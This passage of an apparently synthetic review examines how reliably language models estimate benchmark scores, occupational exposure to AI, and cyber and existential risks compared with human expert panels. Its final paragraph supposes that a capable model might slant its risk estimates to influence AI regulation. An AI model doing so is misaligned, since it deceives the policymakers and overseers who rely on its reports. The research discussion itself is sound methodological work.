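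One written rationale shows how an estimator can predict a score by ranking the agents. The estimator placed GPT-4o below Claude 4.5 Sonnet (60%) and Claude 4.1 and 4 Opus (38%) but above o3-mini (22.5%), and estimated about 30%. The published score is 12.5%. The arithmetic was reasonable, but GPT-4o was actually weaker than o3-mini on this test. An estimate based on neighbouring scores can look precise even when the ranking behind it is wrong.

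Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, show how far interpolation can go without a language model. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which fills less than a quarter of the possible combinations. Their method, BenchPress, estimates the missing scores. It first stretches the scale near 0 and 100, where scores bunch together, and puts the benchmarks on a common scale. The prediction for model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is then

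$$\hat x_{mb}=\bar x+(\bar x_m-\bar x)+(\bar x_b-\bar x)+u_{m1}v_{b1}+u_{m2}v_{b2}.$$

Here $\bar x$ is the overall average, $\bar x_m$ is the model's average and $\bar x_b$ is the benchmark's average. The last two terms adjust for models that are unusually good or bad at certain kinds of test, using two fitted numbers for each model ($u$) and two for each benchmark ($v$). The method then converts the result back to the original scale.

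When the researchers hid half of each model's known scores, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. This is not directly comparable with the average errors of Lorenz and Fritz's estimators, because a few very large misses raise an average but hardly affect a median. BenchPress also uses the model's scores on other benchmarks, which the estimators did not have when predicting Cybench or CyberGym scores. Still, a formula with no information about what any benchmark measures can often get within 5 points, so errors of that size are not good evidence that an estimator understands the tasks.

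Smaller prediction errors might not mean much. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, different testing software can change a model's score on the same benchmark by more than 5 points, and randomness in the model's answers can change it by 1 to 3 points.

The language models could judge relative capability, which the simple averages could not. They mostly placed an agent correctly among the others from its name and, usually, a short description. But the other agents' scores supplied the scale for converting that position into a percentage. GPT-5.1's large error without those scores suggests that it estimated the scale poorly on its own.

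Predicting a score is a harder test of judgement when the general ranking of models gives the wrong answer. On BountyBench, an agent using o3 with OpenAI's Codex coding tool patched 90% of the flaws, while an agent using the same model with only a basic command line patched 35%. Predicting this gap requires knowing that the coding tool makes a large difference to patching. But an estimator could have copied the pattern from the prompt, which contained the patching scores of two other agents with coding tools, 87.5% and 90%.

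EvalCast tests a different ability, because the model stays almost the same while the test changes. The estimator has to judge how hard an unfamiliar task is without any scores on that task for reference. This is closer to what people want to know when they ask whether an AI system could do a new kind of work. The average error in this setting is about 15 points.

### A model stronger than any shown

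Interpolation requires known values on both sides. Leave-one-out prediction nearly always provides them, because the researchers hide one agent at a time and leave the others, including the newest, in the list. For example, the hidden score of Claude 4.5 Opus on Cybench lies between 60% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 93% for Claude Opus 4.6. An estimate based only on its place between those two could use the midpoint, 76.5%, which is 5.5 points below the true score of 82%.

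Someone estimating the capability of the next model has no higher score to use as an upper bound. For example, if we remove every Cybench score above 40%, the highest remaining score is 39%, for Grok 4.1 Thinking. The estimator could not tell from the shortened list whether a somewhat stronger agent should score 45%, 60% or 82%. They would need to judge how quickly capability is increasing and how much harder the remaining tasks are.

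Only one of the 20 Cybench agents and one of the 23 CyberGym agents outscored all the others, so the average errors contain little information about predictions for a hidden agent that did better than every agent in the prompt. Lorenz and Fritz report that the largest calibration gap on CyberGym was at the top of the scale, where the prediction was for such an agent. EvalCast's main dataset doesn't provide the missing evidence, since it covers only GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are older and weaker than GPT-5.

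A more realistic test would hide an agent's score together with the scores of all agents released after it. In a similar test of BenchPress, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 newly released models using only data from before each release, plus five of the new model's own scores. The median error was 4.83 points. Those five scores matter because new models can differ from older ones as a group. If all new models are better than the old pattern suggests, predictions based on that pattern will be too low. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) makes a separate correction for this shift.

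Once a model exists, a few early test results can reveal such a shift. The SaferAI prompt asks about attackers using a hypothetical AI system, so no such results are available. If that system is more capable than any tested so far, the small errors on Cybench and CyberGym are a poor guide to how wrong the estimate might be.

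## Ratings of how much work AI can do, repeated with different models

A rating such as "AI can do 40% of a payroll clerk's work" has no agreed outcome to compare it with, unlike a predicted benchmark score. Economists want such figures for every occupation, and since 2023 they have often asked language models for them. Researchers most often test these ratings by repeating them with another prompt or model and seeing how much they change.

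### The 2023 rubric

Many later studies copy or adapt the method of Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They took 19,265 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and rated each one's exposure to language models. A task is exposed if access to a language model, or to software built on one, would at least halve the time a worker needs for it without lowering quality. Their rubric, or scoring guide, has four labels:

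- E0: no such saving
- E1: a saving with the language model alone
- E2: a saving only with additional software built on the model
- E3: a saving only if the system can also handle images

Economists often convert E0 to 0, E1 to 1, and both E2 and E3 to 0.5. An occupation's exposure score is the average of its tasks' scores, usually weighted by importance or time. A task scores 1 if AI halves the time it takes, so a job with a score of 1 could still need half its current hours of human work. For the same reason, a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that AI can do 40% of the job.

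Both people and GPT-4 applied the rubric. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) report in *Nine Raters, One Index* that GPT-4's labels matched the human ones for 66% of 2,087 work activities. Eloundou and colleagues had tuned GPT-4's prompt to make its labels agree with a sample of their own, which probably raised that figure.

The estimates depended more on how exposure was defined than on who applied the definition. By the human labels, 3% of US workers had over half their tasks exposed to language models alone. Counting additional software and other generative models raised the share to as much as 49%.

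*Large Language Models at Work in China's Labor Market* (2023) lists scores from three models beside those of human experts. The models' scores differed for aircraft and marine technicians, with 0.09 from GPT-4, 0.14 from InternLM and 0.62 from GLM. The experts' score was 0.37.

### The same tasks, newer models

In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) applied the 2023 rubric to the same tasks with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The models' labels matched on only 57% to 73% of tasks, and mean exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51.

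Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Two raters who assigned labels at random, with half the tasks E0, a quarter E1 and a quarter E2, would agree on 37.5% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In the example, 57% agreement gives a kappa of 0.31. The actual figure for Gemini and Claude was 0.36, according to Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*.

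The same occupation could look safe or threatened depending on which model rated it. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an article about the study, reports that Claude rated accountants as highly exposed while Gemini ranked them much lower. One model rated 3% of occupations as high risk, while another gave that rating to 51%.

Economists use exposure scores to test whether employment changed differently in more exposed occupations. Yin and colleagues ran this test with each model's scores. In data on individuals, the size of the estimated effect varied 2.4-fold across models. In data on counties, the estimate was significantly negative with one model's scores and positive but statistically insignificant with another's. Yin's opinion piece *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026) describes the county results as predicted losses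 under one model and predicted gains under another, which overstates the second result.

### How rating errors change a later estimate

Purely random errors in the ratings would shrink the estimated effect but would not normally reverse it. If each rating is the true exposure $x^*$ plus an unrelated error $e$, a regression on the ratings finds the true effect multiplied by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x^*)}{\mathrm{Var}(x^*)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

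Differences in scale are also fairly harmless. Adding 0.2 to every score doesn't change the estimated effect, and doubling the spread of the scores halves it.

A bigger problem arises when a model's errors depend on the type of work. Suppose employment growth $y$ depends on exposure and on how easily people can do the job from home, $w$:

$$y=-x^*+2w.$$

To keep the arithmetic simple, let $x^*$ and $w$ be unrelated, each with a variance of 1. Model A slightly overrates jobs that people can do from home, and model B overrates them more:

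$$x_A=x^*+0.2w,\qquad x_B=x^*+0.8w.$$

An economist who regresses employment growth on the ratings alone gets

$$b_A=\frac{-1+0.4}{1.04}=-0.58,\qquad b_B=\frac{-1+1.6}{1.64}=+0.37.$$

The true effect is −1. The regression estimate is too small with model A's ratings and has the wrong sign with model B's, although the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.89. The economist could recover −1 from either set by adding $w$ to the regression, but would have to know that working from home matters and be able to measure it.

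### Nine models and British jobs

Henseke and colleagues tried to find out which changes to the rating process matter most. They paired 44 general work activities, such as writing long documents, with 25 groups of occupations, and had nine models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Z.ai rate all 1,100 combinations. Their rubric kept the four labels but lowered the required time saving to 25%. Each model gave a probability for every label instead of choosing one. The researchers then weighted each activity by how important British workers had said it was in their own jobs.

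The share of British jobs with an exposure score above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending only on the model. The mean score varied much less, from 0.29 to 0.46. A cut-off exaggerates differences between models when many jobs score close to it. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.07, raising the mean from 0.29 to 0.46 would raise the share above 0.5 from 0.1% to 28%.

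The models agreed much better on which jobs were more exposed. Rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. The next table shows how similarly two sets of ratings ordered the 1,100 combinations when only one thing changed. A value of 1 means the ratings were identical apart from a constant difference.

| What changed | Consistency of a single rating |
|---|---|
| Random seed, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.96 |
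| Random seed, GPT-4o | 0.89 |
| Prompt wording, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 |
| Model version, OpenAI | 0.84 |
| Model version, Google | 0.75 |
| Company | 0.76 |

Repeating a prompt with the same model therefore makes the ratings look more stable than they are. Switching between versions of Google's model changed the order as much as switching to another company's model. The last two rows each compare only three models, so the figures could easily differ with other models.

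Changing the question affected the ratings more than changing the model did. When Henseke and colleagues used the original 2023 rubric, with one label per task, the ratings agreed at only 0.57 with the same model's ratings under the new rubric. Raising the required time saving from 25% to 50%, with everything else unchanged, cut the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 from 29% to 4% but hardly changed the order of the jobs.

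These results seem to conflict with Yin's remark in the Northwestern article that the models' rankings "barely correlate". The format of the ratings may explain part of the difference. If a model gives one label per task, a task on the border between E0 and E1 has to score either 0 or 1, but if the model gives probabilities, the score can fall in between. The two studies also used different models and tasks.

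Henseke and colleagues then repeated their economic analyses with each model's scores. The pay gap between more and less exposed occupations narrowed after 2022 with all nine sets of scores, although the trend had begun before ChatGPT. Job adverts for more exposed occupations also initially appeared to decline with all nine. After the researchers allowed for a separate trend in jobs that people can do from home, the analysis showed a significant increase with seven models' scores and a small decrease with the other two. The first result for job adverts was therefore unreliable even though all nine models agreed on it, because the analysis had left out the trend in home working.

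### Eleven versions of a prompt

Ledingham and colleagues rated 2.7 million tasks from job adverts for the UK civil service. Before choosing their final prompt, they tested eleven versions on 5,623 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The versions were the original, an identical rerun and nine altered prompts. The original asked for one sentence of reasoning, then a score from 0 to 1 for how much time AI could save.

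The table shows the share of tasks whose score stayed within 0.1 of the original. It also shows how far the overall distribution of scores shifted, as a multiple of the shift from the rerun.

| Change to the prompt | Scores within 0.1 | Shift in distribution |
|---|---|---|
| None (rerun) | 94.6% | 1.0 |
| Remove the numeric bands | 85.6% | 27.2 |
| Remove the reasoning instruction | 89.7% | 12.4 |
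| Remove the whole rubric | 83.5% | 9.5 |
| Remove the worked examples | 93.3% | 8.3 |
| Use three bands instead of five | 92.3% | 6.4 |
| Remove the band descriptions | 91.9% | 4.8 |
| Remove a field for the type of exposure | 94.6% | 4.5 |
| Add an expert role | 94.3% | 4.2 |
| State the time savings as percentages | 94.2% | 2.9 |

The numeric bands linked descriptions to scores, for example 0.6 to 0.8 for tasks where AI can draft the output and a person reviews it. Removing the numbers lowered scores by 13% on average. The multiple of 27 makes the drop seem larger than it was because a rerun barely shifts the distribution. Removing the whole rubric changed more individual scores but shifted the distribution less, probably because increases and decreases partly cancelled out.

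In a test of only one model, having the model reason before giving a score clearly affected its ratings, though not necessarily for the better, while giving it an expert role made little difference. Ledingham and colleagues kept the bands, the reasoning and the rubric, but redefined the score as the share of a task's content that current AI systems could perform.

With the final prompt, the average score still depended on the model, from 0.27 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.44 for Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3. Rank correlations among the eight models ranged from 0.71 to 0.87. Many of the strongest disagreements concerned junior clerical tasks, which about half the models scored near zero and the other half scored high. The models' written reasons showed that they interpreted the need for a person or for physical work differently.

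Older versions of two of the models gave scores about 0.1 lower than the newer versions. For whole jobs, the old and new versions' scores correlated at 0.54 for Llama and 0.36 for Amazon's Nova, compared with 0.68 between two current models from different companies. The prompt refers to "current AI systems", so the older versions may have been rating weaker systems. If so, switching to a newer version changes both the model doing the rating and the AI systems being rated.

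### A steadier rubric

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, found much closer agreement. Their index concerns how feasible it is to train AI on a task by reinforcement learning, in which a system practises and receives rewards for success. A model first decides whether the task requires substantial physical work. If it does, the task scores zero. Otherwise the model gives eight scores from 1 to 10, covering questions such as whether software can simulate the task and whether someone can verify the result. The average $\bar S$ of the eight becomes a score from 0 to 100:

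$$\mathrm{RL}=\frac{\bar S-1}{9}\times 100.$$

Across 894 occupations, scores from Gemini 3.8 Flash correlated at 0.971 with those from GPT-5.6 Luna and at 0.965 with those from GLM-5.3. But GLM-5.3 gave higher scores on average, with a mean of 33.1 compared with 29.0 for Gemini and 29.3 for GPT. Its mean was 14% higher than Gemini's, a far smaller difference than the 3.6-fold one with the 2023 rubric.

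Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink did not test which features of the rubric produced this agreement, but the physical rule probably contributed a lot. It gives a zero to 44% of tasks, and pairs of models agreed on it for 94% to 95% of them. Suppose each model passes a share $q$ of tasks, both models pass a share $q_2$, and the tasks that pass have a mean score $m$ and a standard deviation $s$. If the two models' scores for those tasks were completely unrelated, their correlation across all tasks would still be

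$$r=\frac{m^2(q_2-q^2)}{m^2q(1-q)+qs^2}.$$

The published figures imply that $q$ is 0.56, $q_2$ is about 0.53 and $m$ is about 52. If we guess that $s$ is 15, $r$ is about 0.75. The actual correlations for single tasks were 0.87 to 0.90, so agreement about which tasks are physical could explain much of the correlation. The rule also settles in advance the issue the models disagreed on for clerical work in the civil service.

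Each occupation's score averages about 20 tasks, so errors on individual tasks partly cancel, which would explain why the correlation is higher for occupations than for tasks. Averaging eight scores may also help, but less if the model makes the same mistake in all eight. The occupation correlations of about 0.97 are therefore not directly comparable with Yin and colleagues' 57% to 73%, which measure agreement on the labels of single tasks.

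The models and the question were also new. Researchers could separate these causes by running the 2023 rubric with the same three models, then running the new rubric without the physical rule.

### A fixed reasoning protocol

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, prescribe how the model should reason. Their system prompt describes the AI system in detail: a leading chatbot that can browse the web and use ordinary office software with the worker's permissions, but has no custom connection to company databases. The model also receives up to five relevant passages from news or research and six survey results about the occupation, such as how often it involves face-to-face discussion. It then has to

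1. split the task into two to five subtasks that a worker would actually perform,
2. give each subtask a label from E0 to E3,
3. label the whole task according to the subtasks that take up most of the worker's time, and
4. explain the result in one paragraph before stating the final label.

The third step prevents a model from labeling a task as exposed just because AI can speed up a minor part of it. For example, AI might draft the notes for a physical inspection, but the task stays at E0 if the inspection takes most of the time. The numbers come entirely from converting the labels, since the model isn't prompted for a percentage or a confidence level.

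Seven open-weight models rated 18,796 combinations of occupation and task with this prompt and with a shorter one that left out the passages, the survey results and the subtask procedure. The additions lowered the average task score from 0.47 to 0.31, and the share of US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 fell from 53% to 30%. The longer prompt was no better at ranking tasks that people had used Claude for above tasks they had not. Its AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.81 for the shorter prompt. Because Mouchel and colleagues removed all the additions together, the effect of the subtask procedure alone is unknown.

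The value given to E2 and E3 also had a large effect. With the longer prompt, 14 million workers were in occupations above 0.5 if these labels counted as zero, and 49 million if they counted in full. Choosing the value means deciding how much credit to give software that doesn't exist yet, so a more accurate model could not determine the right value.

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) also splits tasks, but assigns each part a share of the task's time. One language model divided 19,281 tasks into 99,157 subtasks. Models from three companies then rated each subtask in three ways, including how much of its time AI could save. All three used the same subtasks and time shares, so a mistake in the division would affect all their scores without showing up as disagreement. Unlike exposure, the time a task takes has a true value, so researchers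 could check the estimates against records of people at work.

### Agreement and accuracy

Henseke and colleagues divide the rating that model $r$ gives to a task $c$ into four parts:

$$G_c(r)=G_c^*+b_c+\delta_c(r)+u_c(r).$$

$G_c^*$ is the true exposure, $b_c$ is an error common to all the models, $\delta_c(r)$ is a tendency specific to a company's models or to a version, and $u_c(r)$ is the remaining error. Comparing models gives information about the last two but not about $b_c$, because every model's rating contains the same $G_c^*+b_c$. If nine models all overrated legal work by 0.2, comparing their ratings would not reveal the error.

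The models could plausibly share an error because they learn from overlapping text. That text probably includes years of articles about which jobs AI threatens, and possibly earlier exposure scores, so a rating may partly reflect prevailing opinion.

Statistical corrections that rely on agreement have the same limit. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) estimates how often each of four models gives each label to tasks with a given true label. The true labels are unknown, so the method infers them from the models' ratings. The paper's corrected exposure score correlates at 0.96 with scores from GPT-4 and ChatGPT-5 but at only 0.07 with a score based on patent texts. This shows that agreement among language models need not extend to other methods, though it doesn't prove the models wrong, because the patent score may measure something else.

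The ratings can also be compared with records of actual AI use, but those records have biases too. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, found that switching from one platform's records to another's changed an estimated employment effect by a factor of 1.9. The Claude usage measure in Mouchel and colleagues' ranking test isn't independent of the ratings, because it counts a task as zero if GPT-4's 2023 score for it was below 0.5.

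Repeating the ratings with different models measures how consistent they are. If the models give very different ratings, at least some of the ratings are wrong or the models interpret the question differently. Close agreement shows that a rating is repeatable, but checking whether it is right would require testing the claim itself, for example by giving workers an AI system for a sample of their tasks and measuring whether it halves the time they take at the same quality.

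## Estimates that cannot be checked, compared with human experts

Researchers could test an exposure rating by timing workers, but they can't easily run an experiment to test how much an AI capability would raise the risk of a disaster. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports how 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters answered such a question. The median expert estimate for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

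Even if those capabilities arrive, a decade without such an epidemic would be consistent with both figures. Researchers who ask a language model questions like this therefore usually compare its answers with those of human experts.

### Nine experts and five personas

SaferAI made the most direct comparison in its report on cybercrime, which some later papers cite as Barrett et al. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe nine criminal scenarios and estimate the yearly damage from each as

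$$\text{attackers}\times\text{attempts per attacker}\times\text{chance of success}\times\text{damage per success}.$$

The chance of success is itself a product of the chances at each step of the attack.

Human experts made estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Nine of the 43 invited experts took part. Following the IDEA protocol, each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of AI capability, then revised the estimates after an online discussion. For comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered in five expert roles, using a multi-step SaferAI prompt. It answered only once in each role because a second round had shown no clear benefit in early tests.

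Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage in dollars, were often lower, by as much as 70%.

These differences grow when the factors are multiplied. Suppose a model's estimates are 40% below the experts' for each of attackers, attempts and damage, and 6% below for each of six steps. Its total is about 15% of theirs (0.6³ × 0.94⁶ ≈ 0.15). The six small differences alone lower the total by 31%. In the actual comparison, the experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk than Claude's, in some cases more than ten times as large.

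Claude's five roles also agreed with each other more closely than the nine experts did. As AI capability rose, the experts' estimates left more room for extreme losses, which makes sense because nobody has seen such systems in use. Claude's estimates showed no clear trend. A decision-maker who relied on Claude's numbers would therefore see a lower risk and less uncertainty about it.

The experts were not a perfect standard either. One gave a value three times lower than the figure for a world without AI, apparently having overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer at every capability level for one factor. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were farther from the group's average. The correlation averaged only 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts.

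### Estimates that rise and fall with capability

Malcolm Murray and his colleagues observed that the risk implied by Claude's estimates rises and falls as AI capability grows, whereas the risk implied by the experts' estimates rises steadily. The hypothetical AI system in the prompt can also solve every easier benchmark task, so the estimate for a harder task should never be lower than the estimate for an easier one. Checking this does not require knowing the correct values, and Claude's estimates failed on some factors.

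Murray and colleagues suggest several explanations. Claude may have responded to each task's relevance to the criminal step as well as its difficulty. It may also have judged difficulty better than the researchers did when they ranked the tasks. The experts saw all five tasks together, which could have encouraged them to write numbers in ascending order.

The format probably affects the estimates. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated an earlier SaferAI study with other models, each simulated expert could see its previous answers, and the average estimates rose with every harder task. This steady rise is weak evidence of good judgement, because anyone who remembers their last answer can simply give a higher one for a harder task.

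In two of the nine scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, Claude's estimates implied less risk with the best AI of late 2025 than with no AI at all. Its written reasons included the possibility that AI tools would mislead skilled criminals or slow them down. But part of the drop came from the width of its ranges. For quantities, the researchers fit a curve with lower limit $a$, peak $m$ and upper limit $b$, whose mean is

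$$\mu=\frac{a+4m+b}{6}.$$

Suppose the best estimate without AI is 10 attackers, with limits of 5 and 75, which gives a mean of 20. If the model then raises the best estimate to 12 for attackers with AI, but sets limits of 8 and 16, the mean falls to 12. The mean has fallen by 40% even though the best estimate has risen by 20%.

No human estimates exist for these two scenarios or six of the others. One cybersecurity expert reviewed Claude's values for implausible ones, but that is a much weaker check than a separate panel. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

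### How close is close?

The earlier SaferAI study had two human panels, so the gap between a model's estimates and people's can be compared with the gap between people's own estimates. The experts estimated the chance that someone would succeed in creating malicious software with AI's help at five levels of capability, given a 25% chance without AI. Lorenz and Fritz put the same questions to GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, with five simulated experts per model and a simulated mediator who summarised the first round.

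| Panels compared | Average difference |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and human panel A | 5.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and human panel A | 12.8 points |
| Human panels A and B | 16.6 points |

GPT-5.1 was closer to panel A than panel B was. But it can't have been close to both. If $d$ is the average absolute difference between two panels,

$$d(\text{GPT},B)\;\ge\;d(A,B)-d(\text{GPT},A)=16.6-5.0=11.6.$$

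GPT-5.1 was therefore at least 11.6 points from panel B. Claude's estimates were generally above panel A's, and panel B's were below panel A's. If that held at every level, Claude and panel B were about 29 points apart. The data don't show which panel was right, so GPT-5.1's 5.0-point distance from panel A shows only that it gave answers that one reasonable group of experts might have given.

The average also obscures a large gap on one task, called "Unbreakable", for which the models' panels estimated 51% to 61% and the human panels 30% to 39%. The experts had pointed out that the time people took to solve this task made it look harder than it was. The models may have relied on the solving time without correcting for this.

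Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the ransomware study with the same two models. The models' probabilities were again close to the experts', but their quantities were not. These are the final medians at the highest level of AI capability:

| Quantity | Without AI | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 27 | 175 | 30 |
| Attempts per attacker | 200 | 310 | 900 | 400 |

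Claude Sonnet 4.5 had tended to give lower quantities than the experts, while Claude Opus 4.1 gave much higher ones here. The direction of the difference depends on the model, so we can't correct for a general tendency of language models to be cautious about quantities.

The written reasons don't explain the gap. Both models' reasons included limits such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but GPT-5.1 estimated about 2.7 times as many attackers as without AI, and Claude about 18 times as many. A reader who checks whether the argument sounds sensible could accept either number. Lorenz and Fritz used another model to label the reasons across all the questions with 11 patterns, such as naming a technical limit or referring to the figure without AI. These labels explained only 1.8% of the variation in the estimates beyond what the panel and the question already explained.

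### The ransom question

One disagreement came from the wording of a question. According to the experts' worksheet, without AI, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and those who do pay an average of $550,000. The question was what the average ransom is across all successful attacks. Read literally, this includes victims who pay nothing, so the average is 0.3 × $550,000 = $165,000. The researchers wanted the average among victims who pay, and the human experts answered accordingly.

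Four of the five simulated experts in each model's panel started from $165,000, which already included the 0.3 chance of payment. The risk model applied that chance in a separate step, so using their answers would have counted it twice. Multiplying $165,000 by 0.3 again gives an expected ransom of only $49,500.

Lorenz and Fritz then reworded the question to specify victims who pay. Every simulated expert now started within 6% of $550,000. The table shows the first-round medians in thousands of dollars.

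| Panel | Lowest AI capability | Highest AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, original wording | 180 | 220 |
| GPT-5.1, reworded | 575 | 700 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, original wording | 175 | 575 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, reworded | 575 | 1,000 |
| Human experts, original wording | 550 | 750 |

At the highest capability level, Claude's original answer was 23% below the experts' and its reworded answer was 33% above. In the original answer, Claude had started from the wrong figure and then raised it steeply, so the two differences from the experts partly cancelled out. Someone who looked only at that level might have concluded that Claude had understood the original question better than the reworded one.

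Discussion made the mistake worse in Claude's panel. The one simulated expert that had started from $550,000 gave $575,000 at the lowest capability level. After seeing a summary that gave a mean of $254,000 and remarked that one expert was notably higher, it cut its estimate to $275,000. In GPT-5.1's panel, the corresponding expert kept its estimate and correctly suggested that the others were mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

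Claude didn't mention the $165,000 in its short written reasons. Lorenz and Fritz found it in the longer reasoning text, which they examined because the models' estimates differed so much from the experts'. An ambiguous question would be harder to notice if a model's estimate happened to match the experts'. Researchers could guard against this by having the model restate the quantity, including who or what the average covers, before it gives a number.

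### Five roles are not five experts

A panel of simulated experts can look more independent than it is. On the ransomware questions, first-round estimates from two roles played by the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 4.8 points for the same role played by two different models. After the mediator's summary, the difference between roles fell to 0.5 points, while the difference between models was still 4.4.

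The second round therefore removed most of the disagreement within each panel but hardly any between the models. If a researcher used only one model and reported the final spread, the estimate would look far more certain than it should. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using the first-round spread and the disagreement between models as signs of uncertainty.

The detailed expert profiles may not be necessary. In the malicious software study, replacing them with five identical superforecaster roles changed the average estimates by 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 points for Claude, which is small compared with the 16.6-point difference between the two human panels. Adding a second model is likely to reveal more uncertainty than adding a sixth role.

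### 241 models and one survey question

Kauk asked many more models, 241 from 33 developers, but only one question, the survey question about existential risk from AI. Each model answered five times at every reasoning setting. The table compares the models' answers at their default settings with the answers AI researchers had given to the same question.

| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
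| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The spread of the models' estimates was a fifth of the spread of the researchers' estimates. Part of the difference comes from averaging, because each model's figure is the mean of several runs, while each researcher answered once.

Kauk's measure of reliability shows how much this matters. It is the share of the variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between models and settings, as opposed to chance differences between runs. For a single run it was 0.54. If $r$ is the reliability of one run, the reliability of the average of $k$ runs is

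$$r_k=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r},$$

which gives 0.85 for five runs. From these figures, the standard deviation of single answers would be roughly 5.8 points instead of 4.6, still only a quarter of the researchers'.

The same figures imply that one run typically differs from a model's average by about 4 points. A model that averages 10% could easily answer 6% or 14% on a given run, so a headline about a chatbot's risk estimate may mostly reflect chance.

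More reasoning hardly changed the models' best estimate, but it raised the upper bound of their 90% intervals, allowing for higher risks. Compared with medium reasoning, the upper bound was 1.5 points lower without reasoning and 2.7 points higher at the maximum setting. The lower bound moved much less.

### Judgement or shared text

The models may agree closely because they share training text, which probably includes published surveys on this question. In Kauk's data, 18% of the explanations contained a word such as "survey", "expert" or "forecaster". That count misses explanations where the model used a remembered figure without mentioning it, and may include some that mentioned experts only in passing.

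The models' median of 10% matches neither the survey's median nor its mean, so they can't simply have copied its average. They may have combined many published opinions, or tended towards a round number that readers would see as a sign of concern but not alarm. Training in how to answer sensitive questions could also narrow the range of their answers.

Kauk considers the possibility that newer models base their answers partly on knowledge of what AI systems can do. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for models priced at $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% for those at $16. But price is a rough measure of capability, and expensive models may also differ in their training. Models released after early March 2026 agreed more closely with each other than older ones did, though their estimates weren't higher. Greater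 knowledge could explain the closer agreement, but so could more similar training data.

The number of models adds little if they share their errors. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ equally accurate models contain as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 241 models are worth about two independent judgements. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth about ten. We can't calculate the real figure, because measuring errors requires knowing the true risk.

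Kauk proposes checking whether models' estimates follow their measured capabilities, and whether the estimates stay the same when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. The second test would be especially informative because, if models trained without those figures still clustered around 10%, simple repetition would be a less likely explanation. The cluster could still come from other writing about AI, so this result would not confirm the 10% figure.

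### The dispute over replacing experts

The main argument for using models is practical. Lorenz and Fritz spent about $11 to run the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Claude, and each run took around 11 minutes. A three-round study with human experts typically takes three to four months. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists, who also stressed how few people know both AI and a field such as cybersecurity well enough to give meaningful estimates.

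Models also make it easy to repeat a study. The reworded ransom question is an example, since reconvening nine experts to fix one item would rarely be worth the trouble. Lorenz and Fritz show another use with a 2019 study in which specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. Adding observations made since 2018 to the prompt lowered GPT-5.1's median estimates by 11% to 28%.

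But it is unclear whether that update was an improvement. The new observations differed from the earlier trend by only 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres, well within the measurement error, yet one estimate for the year 2300 fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. Lorenz and Fritz do not say how large the change should have been. Repeating each version several times would show how much of the change was due to chance.

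The same study also gives reason for caution about long-range estimates. For 2050 with strong warming, both models' medians were about half the human experts' median. For 2300, the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6. The study was published before the models' training data ended, so its results may have been in that data, but the models didn't reproduce them.

The strongest objection is that nobody has validated the models' estimates on questions like these. Jackson and colleagues also describe a circularity, because the tool that estimates the risk is built in the same way as the systems that may cause it. A capable system might recognise that its answer will affect AI regulation and slant the answer accordingly. Human experts may have interests of their own, but replacing a panel with copies of one model would put the same bias in every answer.

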